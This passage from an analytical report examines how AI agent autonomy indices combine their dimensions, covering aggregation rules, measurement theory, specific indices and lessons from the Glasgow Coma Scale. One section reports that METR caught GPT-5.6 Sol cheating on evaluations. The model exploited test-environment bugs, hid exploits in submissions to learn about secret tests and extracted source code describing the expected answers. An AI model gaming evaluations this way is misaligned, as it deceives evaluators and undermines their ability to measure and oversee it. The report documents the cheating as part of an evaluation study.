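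Munda and Michela Nardo proposed treating the dimensions as voters. The builder compares agents two at a time and gives each dimension's weight to the agent with the higher rating, splitting the weight if they tie. Waymo beats Claude 2.5 to 1.5, with each getting half a point from their tie on goal complexity. The builder then picks the complete ranking whose ordering of the pairs has the most weight in its favor. For the four systems, this is the same as the ranking by totals.

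Weights in this method can represent importance, whereas in the geometric mean they set trade-offs between dimensions, as they do in a weighted sum, as JRC's *Aggregation rules* (2018) points out. However, this method ignores the size of the differences between scores, so Waymo would beat Claude by the same margin even if Waymo's generality score were 0.

Majority voting can also give contradictory rankings. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, gives an example with three pollutants, whose levels are (2, 6, 3) at the first date, (4, 4, 4) at the second and (1, 5, 5) at the third. Two of the three pollutants rise between the first date and the second, and two rise between the second and the third, so by majority vote pollution went up twice. But two pollutants are lower at the third date than at the first, so by a direct vote between those dates pollution went down.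 A regulator would face the same problem with three versions of an agent whose ratings followed this pattern. Munda and Nardo's search for the best-supported ranking doesn't settle the order, because three different rankings tie with five votes out of nine.

Circles of this kind are hard to avoid. Greco and colleagues call a rule non-compensatory only if the order of two items depends solely on which criteria favour each of them. They cite proofs from the 1970s by Fishburn and by Plott that, under mild assumptions, the only such rule that always gives a complete and consistent ranking is the lexicographic one, which gives one criterion absolute priority. They think this contradicts the purpose of a composite index, which is to summarise all the criteria.

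They therefore relax the definition and score each item by its wins minus its losses against every other item, summed over the criteria. With equal weights, Waymo gets 7, Claude 5, ChatGPT-3.5 −3 and AlphaGo −9. But like average positions, these scores depend on which other agents are on the list. If three more plain chatbots with ChatGPT-3.5's ratings join the list, Claude overtakes Waymo by 14 to 13, because Claude beats each of them on three dimensions and loses on none, while Waymo beats each on three and loses on one.

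### Which rules the scales allow

Measurement theory narrows the choice of rule, because many rules give meaningful rankings only on certain kinds of scale. A ranking is meaningful if it stays the same under every admissible change in the numbers. *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) identifies the rules that meet this condition on interval and ratio scales. It considers only rules that are continuous, so that a tiny change in a rating cannot make the index jump, and that never rank a profile lower because one of its ratings rose. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the corresponding results for ordinal scales.

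| What the dimensions' scales have in common | Rules that give a meaningful ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing (separate ordinal or interval scales) | One dimension alone |
| One shared ordinal scale | Minimum, maximum, median and similar rules |
| Interval scales with a shared unit | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Separate ratio scales | Weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio scales with a shared unit | Every power mean, among others |

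Two dimensions are enough to show why the surprising result in the top row holds. Suppose agent P is rated 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, agent Q is rated 3 on both, and the index ranks P first. If the scales are separate, we can stretch the generality scale until Q's lead on it is enormous and shrink the autonomy scale until P's lead on it is tiny. The ranking must not change, so any lead on autonomy outweighs any lead on generality. Generality could still break ties, but then the tiniest lead on autonomy would suddenly overturn a huge lead on generality, which cannot happen under a continuous rule. The index therefore ranks agents by autonomy alone. The argument also covers ordinal levels, because renumbering an ordinal scale is even less restricted than stretching an interval scale.

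This result is closely related to Arrow's theorem, and Ebert and Welsch describe their method as a social choice approach. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, any method of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking that meets a few reasonable conditions must let one voter always get their way. Here the agents correspond to the candidates and the dimensions to the voters. An index whose scales have no common unit is like an election in which we know each voter's order but cannot compare how strongly two voters feel, which is why Welsch calls the surviving index "dictatorial". In both cases, the solution is to find information that makes the voters, or the dimensions, comparable. The panel judgements of conjoint measurement would supply it by giving all the dimensions a common unit while leaving each dimension's zero arbitrary, and under those conditions a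 weighted arithmetic mean is meaningful.

The rules in the previous section get around the theorem by giving up a property or adding information. Lexicographic ranking gives up continuity, and majority voting gives up consistency. Scoring by wins and losses breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two candidates should depend only on how the voters rank those two, which is why the three chatbots could reverse the order of Claude and Waymo. Welsch thinks this condition hardly matters for a fixed list of countries but cannot be dropped for comparisons over time. A register of AI agents that grows every month needs the condition too. Counting thresholds adds the thresholds themselves as extra information.

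The problem is worst when the dimensions use different types of scale. Some water quality indices combine temperature, an interval scale, with pollutant loads, a ratio scale, and Welsch shows that no meaningful index can combine the two without ignoring one. An autonomy index that combined hours of unattended work with a 0-to-5 level for generality would have the same problem. If every dimension were measured as a count or a duration, the geometric mean would be meaningful. Welsch considers it relatively "prudent" because it allows less compensation than the arithmetic mean, but he warns that its trade-offs may not be the ones a policymaker wants.

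### The AAI-Index

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, November 2025) proposes the AAI-Index, a weighted geometric mean of scores on ten axes. These include autonomy, generality, planning, memory, coordination with other agents, and self-revision, which is how far a system improves itself without human help. The index rescales the raw result on each axis to a score from 0 at a lower anchor to 1 at an upper anchor. Results below the lower anchor count as 0 and results above the upper one as 1. By default, the lower anchor is a strong baseline, such as a tuned single-agent language model, and the upper anchor is a target, such as an expert team. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment (physical action by robots) has 0.5, and every other axis has 1.

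A high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another, although Chojecki calls the index non-compensatory. An agent with 0.25 on one axis and 1 on another gets the same result as an agent with 0.5 on both. Compensation stops only at zero, because a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. This works well as a veto. Within the embodiment axis, for example, a critical safety incident sets a robot's safety score to 0, and no amount of reliable movement can make up for it.

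In other cases, a zero hides differences between systems. Chojecki also defines levels of autonomous AI, and the two lowest are fixed automation scripts and language-model agents that use tools but do not improve themselves. Both score 0 on self-revision by definition, so the AAI-Index is 0 for both a script and an agent that plans its own work. An agent that only equals the baseline on one axis also gets 0. Chojecki gives software agents a separate set of weights, with 0 for embodiment, because under the default weights the lack of a body would also bring their index to zero. The levels avoid these problems because Chojecki assigns them by minimum thresholds on particular axes, not by the index.

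Chojecki describes the index as "scale-invariant under axis-wise monotone transforms absorbed by" the normalisation. A monotone transform is any renumbering that keeps the order. The claim is true for a change of units, because the anchors change along with the results and the axis score stays the same. It is false for monotone transforms in general, as an example with two equally weighted axes and anchors of 0 and 1 shows.

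| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results (autonomy, generality) | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| After taking the square root of the autonomy results | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| With the lower anchor for generality at 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Taking square roots of the autonomy results keeps their order and leaves both anchors where they are, but it reverses the ranking of the agents. In a geometric mean, it has the same effect as halving the weight on autonomy. The normalisation might undo the square root, as "absorbed" suggests, but only if somebody already knows which version of the raw results is right. The claim was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

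Raising the lower anchor for generality also puts X ahead, even without a transform. Ebert and Welsch's result predicts this, because the geometric mean is meaningful for scales with a true zero, and the zero here is a baseline that somebody picked. Chojecki asks for the anchors to be public and fixed for each leaderboard period. That makes scores comparable within a period, but the order of two agents can still depend on which baseline model the builder chose.

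### The Degree of Autonomy score

Banks already sort their statistical models into tiers by how much damage an error could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a July 2026 paper, extend this practice to AI agents with a score built from three ratings. Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst financial or operational harm. Autonomy (A) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score (T) adds up points for the tools an agent can use, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, and stops at 20. The risk score is

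R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

The maximum score is 38. An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in Tier 1, which gets the strictest checks. An agent that scores at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 is in Tier 2, and one that scores below 15.2 is in Tier 3.

The cap on tools is meant to fix what they call the dominance problem. In the simplest formula, I × A plus an unlimited sum of tool points, the tools can outweigh everything else. This is unrelated to one profile dominating another. Their example is a program that indexes documents, has 60 read-only tools, and is rated 2 for impact and 1 for autonomy. The simple formula gives it 32, near the top of their list, while the capped formula gives it 9.2 and Tier 3. In the terms used here, the problem is unlimited compensation, because harmless tools can make up for the absence of any power to do harm.

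Narayanan and Nagaraj claim in their abstract to prove that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier". They argue that tools contribute at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, which is less than the 15.2 needed for Tier 2. This proves only that tools cannot raise an agent out of Tier 3 if its impact times its autonomy is below 12, because the total then stays under 15.2. Tools can raise the tier of other agents. The simulated inventory includes a capital reporting agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4, which earns 24 points without any tools and belongs in Tier 2. Twenty-three tools that only read internal data would bring it to 28.6 and Tier 1. In the inventory as published, 7 of the 17 agents are in a higher tier than they would be without their tool points.

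The cap still keeps the indexer out of the upper tiers, but tools can move an agent across a nearby tier boundary. Read-only tools probably shouldn't have this effect, but a few tools with irreversible effects perhaps should.

### When dimensions interact

The product I × A suggests that impact and autonomy have a greater effect together than separately. Broad permissions are the clearest example. Wider permissions add no risk if a person checks every action an agent takes and stops all the harmful ones, but they add a great deal if nobody checks. A sum of two separate scores can't express this, whatever numbers the builder gives the levels. For wider permissions to add nothing when a person checks every action, they would have to be worth zero extra points, and then they would also add nothing when nobody checks. Two dimensions interact in this sense when the effect of one depends on the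 level of the other.

Multiplying two ratings does not always capture an interaction between them. When both ratings are positive, ranking agents by I × A alone gives the same order as ranking them by the sum log I + log A. The product can behave differently from such a sum when one rating can be zero, as with perfect approval, or when the builder adds the product to something else.

In the Degree of Autonomy score, whether having a tool makes up for a lower impact can depend on the autonomy rating, A. Suppose one agent has an impact of 6 and no tools, and another has an impact of 5 and a single tool for irreversible actions. If a person approves everything (A = 1), the agent with the tool scores higher, 5.0 to 3.6. If nobody reviews anything (A = 5), it scores lower, 17 to 18. An additive rule could not reverse the order this way, because both agents have the same autonomy rating in each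 comparison and it would add the same amount to both scores.

This reversal happens because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy but not the tool score, so a wire-transfer tool adds 2 points whether a person approves each transfer or nobody does. Approval should reduce the points an agent gets for permission to use dangerous tools. Moving the tool score inside the brackets, so that autonomy multiplies both, would fix this.

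The impact and autonomy ratings also overlap. Narayanan and Nagaraj give an impact rating of 10 to an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, and a 5 to an agent whose recommendations a person acts on. Adding a human check can therefore lower both ratings, and the formula multiplies the two reductions. A bank could avoid this by rating impact as if there were no human checks and counting those checks only in the autonomy rating.

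Multiplication also fails to capture some interactions. In the beer game, a higher autonomy score went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. A product of positive ratings goes up whenever one of them does, so it cannot represent this reversal. A grid like the one Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use for efficacy can represent any pattern, but someone has to fill in every cell.

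A builder can also use different rules at different stages, which falls between a single formula and a full grid. The JRC's example is the European Skills Index, which takes arithmetic means within each dimension and a geometric mean across them. For agents, this would let a high score make up for a low one between similar things, such as access to two different databases, but limit this between permissions and freedom from approval.

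A bank could check how much approval should discount the other dimensions. In the Degree of Autonomy score, the impact term for an agent that needs approval for every action is a fifth of the term for one that acts alone. That is accurate if reviewers stop four out of five harmful actions. If the bank's records show that they stop only three out of five, the rating for full approval should be 2 rather than 1.

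## Do the dimensions rise and fall together, and what is lost if they do not?

If every agent that ranks higher on one dimension also ranks at least as high on all the others, arithmetic and geometric means give the same ranking under any positive weights. Disputes over spacing, weights and compensation affect the ranking only when the dimensions rank agents in different orders. How often that happens depends on the agents and on what kind of thing the index measures.

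### Common-cause measures and defined measures

In 1991 Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox distinguished two ways in which a set of items can relate to what it measures. In one, the common-cause measure, the thing measured produces the answers. For example, a pupil's skill at arithmetic affects their answers to all twenty sums on a test, so the answers should correlate. Each answer also depends on some luck, which averaging partly cancels. Dropping one sum doesn't change what the test measures.

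A defined measure is made up of its parts. Socioeconomic status, for example, usually combines income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status, but higher status in this sense doesn't cause the pay rise. The parts need not correlate, and an index without income would measure something else. Bollen and Lennox objected to keeping items that correlate and dropping those that don't, because that practice suits only common-cause measures.

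To tell whether an item is a part of what we are measuring or a symptom of it, we can ask what happens when somebody changes the item directly. Giving a pupil the answer to one sum raises the score but not the skill, so a correct answer is a symptom of skill. Setting AutoGen's human-input parameter to "never" makes the agent more autonomous even if nothing else about it changes, so freedom from approval is a part of autonomy. The same seems true of most permissions.

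If a builder claims that a total measures one underlying autonomy, uncorrelated ratings would count against that claim. If the builder instead defines autonomy as the total, correlations cannot refute the definition, but the builder has to justify the formula. Principal component analysis gives more weight to dimensions that correlate with each other, so it suits the twenty sums better than a list of permissions.

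Even if an index is defined as a combination of dimensions and doesn't measure a single underlying property, the correlations between those dimensions determine how much information is lost. If the dimensions always rise and fall together, readers can infer nearly all of an agent's profile from the total.

### What a Guttman scale would require

Dimensions move together most strictly when they form a Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Suppose an agent may or may not be allowed to read files, edit files, send emails and spend money without approval. These permissions form a Guttman scale if every agent that has one of them also has all those listed before it. Only five of the 16 possible combinations can then occur, and an agent with two permissions must be allowed to read and edit files. An agent allowed only to read files and send emails would break the scale, because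 a count of two would no longer show which permissions an agent has.

For ratings with several levels, the requirement is that the agents form a chain, meaning that in any pair of profiles, one is at least as high as the other on every dimension. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, the longest possible chain goes from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5, 5) one level at a time and contains 21 profiles, one for each total from 0 to 20. Anyone who knew the chain could recover all four ratings from the total.

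SAE International designed its driving levels so that the dimensions come close to rising together. Level 1 is the exception, because it includes some features that only steer and others that only control speed.

A Guttman scale is a hypothesis about a particular set of agents, and a new agent can disprove it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems already do, because in three of the six pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

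### How often would two agents be comparable by chance?

To judge whether three incomparable pairs out of six is a lot, we need to know what unrelated dimensions would produce. Suppose two agents' ratings are independent on every dimension, and the ratings are continuous, so ties never happen. On each dimension the first agent is higher with probability 1/2, like a coin landing heads. The two profiles are comparable only if all d coins land the same way. That happens with probability (1/2)^d for all heads and (1/2)^d for all tails, which add up to

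chance that two profiles are comparable = 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

If the dimensions are independent and ties are impossible, the chance that two agents are comparable, meaning that one is at least as high as the other on every dimension, is 1/8 for four dimensions and 1/64 for seven. Real levels allow ties, which make comparability more likely because an agent can tie with another on one dimension and still dominate it. If all six levels from 0 to 5 are equally likely, the first agent is at least as high as the second on a given dimension with probability 7/12. The chance that they are comparable on d dimensions is then 2 × (7/12)^d − (1/6)^d, where the last term avoids counting identical profiles twice.

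| Dimensions | Continuous ratings | Six equally likely levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Chojecki's index has ten dimensions. If they were unrelated, it could almost never rank two agents without relying on its weights. Pairs of agents that can be ranked without weights are common only if the dimensions are related or the ratings hardly vary.

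### Six systems on seven dimensions

*The Autonomous Agency Scale*, by independent researcher Samuel Presgraves, has enough dimensions to test whether they rise and fall together. In July 2026, Presgraves rated six systems: three task agents (Hermes from Nous Research, Manus, and Claude Code), two consumer assistants (ChatGPT and Siri), and Airi, a companion system he develops himself.

Every dimension has the same six levels: dormant (0), responding to explicit triggers (1), following rules or schedules (2), adapting to context (3), acting from internal state (4), and setting its own goals and operating parameters (5). Presgraves rates each dimension twice, for what the system does while somebody is using it and for what it does during idle periods. The table gives the active rating first.

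| Dimension | Airi | Hermes | Manus | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Temporal persistence | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Environmental agency | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Social agency | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative agency | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
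| Self-awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Goal formation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Average | 3.71 / 3.86 | 2.43 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.71 | 2.29 / 0.57 | 1.71 / 0.29 | 1.57 / 0.86 |

Six systems form 15 pairs. Counting the incomparable ones by hand gives a surprisingly orderly result:

- While the systems are in use, only 2 of the 15 pairs are incomparable, Claude Code with Siri and Claude Code with ChatGPT. Hermes and Manus have identical profiles.
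- During idle periods, 3 of the 15 are incomparable, Siri with Manus, Claude Code and ChatGPT.
- If dominance requires a system to be at least as high on all 14 ratings, 5 of the 15 are incomparable. Manus and ChatGPT join the list, because Manus dominates when in use and ChatGPT dominates when idle.

Within each band, every incomparable pair involves temporal persistence, the ability to keep memory and identity across sessions. Presgraves gives Claude Code only a 1 when active, for keeping context within a single session, while Siri and ChatGPT get a 2 for retrieving data from earlier sessions. Raising Claude Code's rating to 2 would make the six active profiles a chain. Lowering Siri's idle persistence rating from 2 to 0 would do the same for the idle profiles. In each band, then, changing one of the 42 ratings would produce a Guttman scale.

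Unrelated dimensions would be unlikely to produce this. Many of the ratings are tied, so a fairer baseline than 1/64 comes from randomly shuffling each dimension's six active ratings among the systems. On average, about 3 of the 15 pairs would then be comparable, but 13 actually are. For the idle ratings, shuffling gives about 2 comparable pairs, and the actual number is 12.

### Does this mean there is one underlying autonomy?

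Those counts are weak evidence that the seven dimensions share a cause, mainly because Presgraves rated all six systems alone. He watched Airi for about eleven months and rated the other five from public documentation, published system prompts and observed product behaviour. A single rater's general impression of a system can influence every rating he gives it (the halo effect), which makes the dimensions appear to move together. He discloses the conflict of interest and calls the scores provisional.

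Airi accounts for 5 of the 13 comparable active pairs because it dominates every other agent. If its developer rated it one level too high on every active dimension, correcting the ratings would end its dominance over the three task agents and raise the number of incomparable pairs from 2 to 5. The pattern is weaker without Airi but still present, with 8 of the remaining 10 active pairs comparable, against about 3.5 expected by chance. When both bands count, half of those 10 pairs are incomparable.

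Airi's idle ratings also depend on a disputed rule. To get a 4 for idle behaviour, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, which removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. Airi runs on a timer, which looks like a schedule. Presgraves argues that the timer only allocates computing time, while the content of Airi's actions comes from its state. He concedes that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected dimensions at 2. If that happened to all six of Airi's idle 4s, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14 and its lead over Hermes from 2 points to 0.29. Airi would still dominate all five other systems, so the change would affect the partial order much less than the averages.

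I think the near-chain also comes partly from the wording of the scale. For five of the seven dimensions, level 4 requires the system to act on its own initiative in some way: generating unprompted outputs, monitoring its environment without a task, starting social contact, conceiving and publishing its own work, or pursuing its own objectives. One background process that runs without prompts could raise all five ratings. Temporal persistence, the dimension that breaks the chain, has no such wording.

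Presgraves acknowledges that the dimensions closely follow the design of modern agents, so high scores may partly reflect that resemblance. He wants someone to derive the dimensions again from prior theory. He also warns that his averages assume, without proof, that the levels are evenly spaced and that the seven dimensions are equally important. He considers the full profile more meaningful than the averages.

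Presgraves never merges the active and idle averages into one figure, possibly because the ranking would then depend on how many hours a day the systems are in use. Suppose each average were weighted by its share of the day. ChatGPT is 6 points behind Manus on the active total and 1 point ahead on the idle total, so it would rank higher only if the systems were in use for less than a seventh of the day, about 3.4 hours. It would rank above Claude Code if they were in use for less than 6.9 hours. At three hours a day, ChatGPT would count as more autonomous than both task agents, and at eight hours as less autonomous than both. Presgraves lists the weighting of the two bands as an open problem.

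### Counting the profiles behind a total

When agents don't form a chain, a total stands for many different profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, with six levels each, allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 profiles but only 21 totals. The middle total is the most crowded:

- There are 286 ways to write 10 as a sum of four whole numbers, counting different orders separately and allowing zeros.
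- In 140 of them one number is 6 or more, which is above the top level.
- That leaves 286 − 140 = 146 profiles with a total of 10, including ChatGPT-3.5's.

Eighty different profiles add up to Waymo's total of 14. With seven dimensions, the 279,936 possible profiles share only 36 totals, and 24,017 of them add up to 17, the total that Hermes and Manus both have when active.

The loss can also be measured in yes-or-no questions. If all 1,296 profiles are equally likely, identifying one takes about 10.3 well-chosen questions on average, and knowing the total removes the need for only about 3.8 of them. This is the worst case, since related dimensions make some profiles much likelier than others. If the profiles form a chain, the total is enough to identify the profile.

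If one agent scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, its total is also higher. Two agents with the same total but different profiles must therefore each be ahead on at least one dimension. The total does not show which dimensions those are.

Whether the lost information matters depends on the decision. ChatGPT-3.5, at (2, 2, 3, 3), has the same total as a hypothetical irrigation controller at (5, 3, 1, 1), which opens and closes valves on a farm unsupervised. A regulator deciding which systems need an emergency shut-off would want to treat them differently, because the controller acts directly on the physical world and ChatGPT-3.5 only writes answers for people to read. A regulator deciding who must file a one-page registration might be content to treat them alike. In the second case, it does no harm that 145 other combinations of scores have the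 same total as ChatGPT-3.5.

Losing information is harmless if the decision would be the same for every profile that shares a total. The 1,296 profiles are too many to check individually, but the people making the decision could compare pairs that have equal totals and are likely to occur. If they would treat even one pair differently, the total omits something they need. Hermes and Manus, for example, have identical active averages, but Hermes runs a nightly self-improvement cycle and scores 1.86 when idle, while Manus scores 0.71. That difference would matter to a company that staffs its monitoring desk only during office hours.

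### Single numbers that come from a statistical model

Some well-known single numbers for AI avoid hand-picked weights by fitting a model to test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that test designers developed for exams. Each AI model has one capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a, which says how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

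expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(c − d))).

Fitting the index means choosing the values of c, d and a that best reproduce the observed scores. The index is a common-cause measure, because one capability is supposed to produce all the results. It is also a Guttman scale with noise, because with positive slopes a higher c means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the expected profiles form a chain. If one model regularly beat another on coding and lost to it on images, this would count only as error under the formula. Unlike a total of autonomy ratings, the index can therefore be tested against its own data.

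The time horizon, published by METR, has a similar structure but uses one kind of difficulty. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against human time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness of the curve, the curve has the form

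chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k).

The agent's chance of success is one half when t, the time a task takes a person, equals the horizon h. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 30 minutes. The horizon is measured in hours, so it is on a ratio scale, unlike an autonomy level.

METR states that its time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. Presgraves calls this capability measure "orthogonal by construction" to self-initiated behaviour. That slightly overstates the case, because two things can be defined separately and still rise together, for example because developers give more freedom to models that make fewer mistakes.

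Even for capability, measuring difficulty on one dimension leaves a lot out. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on around a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If human time were all that made a task hard, it would succeed about half the time on each of these tasks. Two agents with the same horizon could fail on different tasks.

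### Does one capability number carry over to other work?

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the Epoch index went with a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. When two measures made by different methods rise together, that is some evidence of a shared cause. But Naam then compares the horizons this rule predicts with figures from inside two companies. At Google, agents reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes, and the predicted horizon was 41 times as long. At OpenAI, they reached it on tasks of 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted the figure upward, and the predicted horizon was 33 times as long.

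Some of that gap comes from the measurement method. METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth as long. Naam accepts this but notes that it cannot explain a factor of 33. Benchmarks also favour tasks whose success a program can check. METR acknowledges this bias and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

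OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average hides large differences between kinds of work. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems. The average is therefore a bad guide for a manager deciding whether to let an agent launch a training run. The differences don't refute a single capability number, though, since some work may be harder for every agent. Refuting it would require two agents that do best at different things.

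METR has widened its tests in response to similar worries. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but their judgement lagged. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon averaged over both kinds of work would describe neither well.

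### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A fitted number still depends on decisions that the published figure doesn't show. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. It said results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models outgrew the task suite. The choice of tasks also affects the number, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January, most of the new values stayed within the old confidence intervals.

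By June the choice of method mattered far more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Once, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. Another time, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

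| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three values is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model on the same tasks. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three values as robust, and it considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours. To judge the model, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

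Reporting only "11.3 hours" would have followed the standard method but left out the test's most important finding, the agent's cheating. There is a good case for counting a cheat as a failure of capability, because the agent did not solve the task it was given. But breaking the limits of a task is also evidence of more autonomy, because the agent acted with less direction than its user intended. The standard method nevertheless lowers the agent's score for each such attempt. A profile could report the horizon and the cheating rate side by side, so that nobody has to decide in advance whether breaking the rules raises or lowers the score.

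## What happened when medicine, engineering and economics used single scores?

Autonomy indices are too new for anyone to have compared them with how the agents later behaved. Other fields have used single scores for decades, and five of these scores have been in use long enough to show how relying on a total affects decisions.

### Glasgow Coma Scale

In 1974 Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett, neurosurgeons in Glasgow, published a standard scale for describing how conscious a patient is after a head injury. A doctor or nurse records the patient's best eye response (levels 1 to 4), verbal response (1 to 5) and motor response (1 to 6). According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the scale's official website, the numbers came later, to make it easier to enter findings into a databank, and the total was meant to summarise groups of patients. Clinicians then adopted the total as shorthand for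 an individual patient's condition. They call an injury mild at 13 to 15, moderate at 9 to 12 and severe at 8 or below.

The three responses allow 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 profiles but only 13 totals. Only the totals 3 and 15 correspond to a single profile. The other 118 profiles share 11 totals, and 18 of them add up to 9.

In *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score*, Healey, Osler and colleagues (2003) used records of 204,181 trauma patients to check whether patients with the same total score had the same prospects. A total score of 4 can come from three profiles, each one level above the minimum on a single response.

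| Response above the minimum | Profile (eye, verbal, motor) | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 1, 1, 2 | 52% |
| Verbal | 1, 2, 1 | 73% |
| Eye | 2, 1, 1 | 81% |

In the first row, 48% of patients died, compared with 19% in the last row. Counting every one-level step as one point was therefore wrong, at least for predicting death.

Healey and colleagues also found that the motor response alone predicted survival almost as well as the total. Given a randomly chosen survivor and a randomly chosen patient who died, the total ranks the survivor higher about 89% of the time and the motor response about 87%, counting ties as half. They proposed using only the motor response in models that predict outcomes, partly because doctors can still test it in a patient with a breathing tube, who cannot speak.

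Later work limits that proposal to the worst injuries. *Differential effects of the Glasgow Coma Scale Score and its components* (Reith, Lingsma and Gabbe, 2017) analysed 54,069 patients with brain injuries from two trauma registries and a drug trial. From 3 to 7, the total rises almost entirely because the motor response improves. From 8 to 12, the motor response hardly changes, and the total rises mainly because the eye and verbal responses improve. Among patients with a total of 14, 73% had lost their point on the verbal response. Although the formula is the same throughout, a one-point difference mostly reflects movement at the bottom of the range and speech near the top. An autonomy total could behave the same way if, for example, weak agents differed mainly in efficacy and strong ones mainly in freedom from approval.

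Death rates differed significantly between profiles with the same total at every total from 4 to 14, except 6 and 7. But the total predicted deaths across all patients almost as well as the separate responses did. In the three datasets, the separate responses explained 21.1%, 21.6% and 26.8% of the variation in deaths, and the total explained 20.2%, 20.5% and 26.3%. Reith and colleagues call the loss of information considerable, but these differences hardly support that. Both findings can hold because a patient with an unusual profile can have a risk far from the average for that total without affecting the overall statistics much.

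*The Glasgow Coma Scale at 40 years* (Teasdale, Maas and colleagues, 2014), co-written by one of the scale's originators, advises doctors to describe an individual patient by the three components and to use the total to characterise groups. A register of AI agents could likewise publish a profile for each agent and use totals only for statistics about many agents. British head injury guidelines use both the total and the components for individual patients. A sustained one-point drop in the total calls for an urgent review by the supervising doctor, with more weight given to a drop in the motor response. A two-point drop in the motor response or a three-point drop in the eye or verbal response also calls for a review.

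Raters also agree less about the total than about its parts. In a systematic review summarised in *Frequently Asked Questions*, agreement exceeded a kappa of 0.6 in 89% of the findings for the eye response, 88% for the verbal response and 94% for the motor response, but in only 77% for the total. A likely reason is that two raters give the same total only if they agree on all three responses or their disagreements cancel out.

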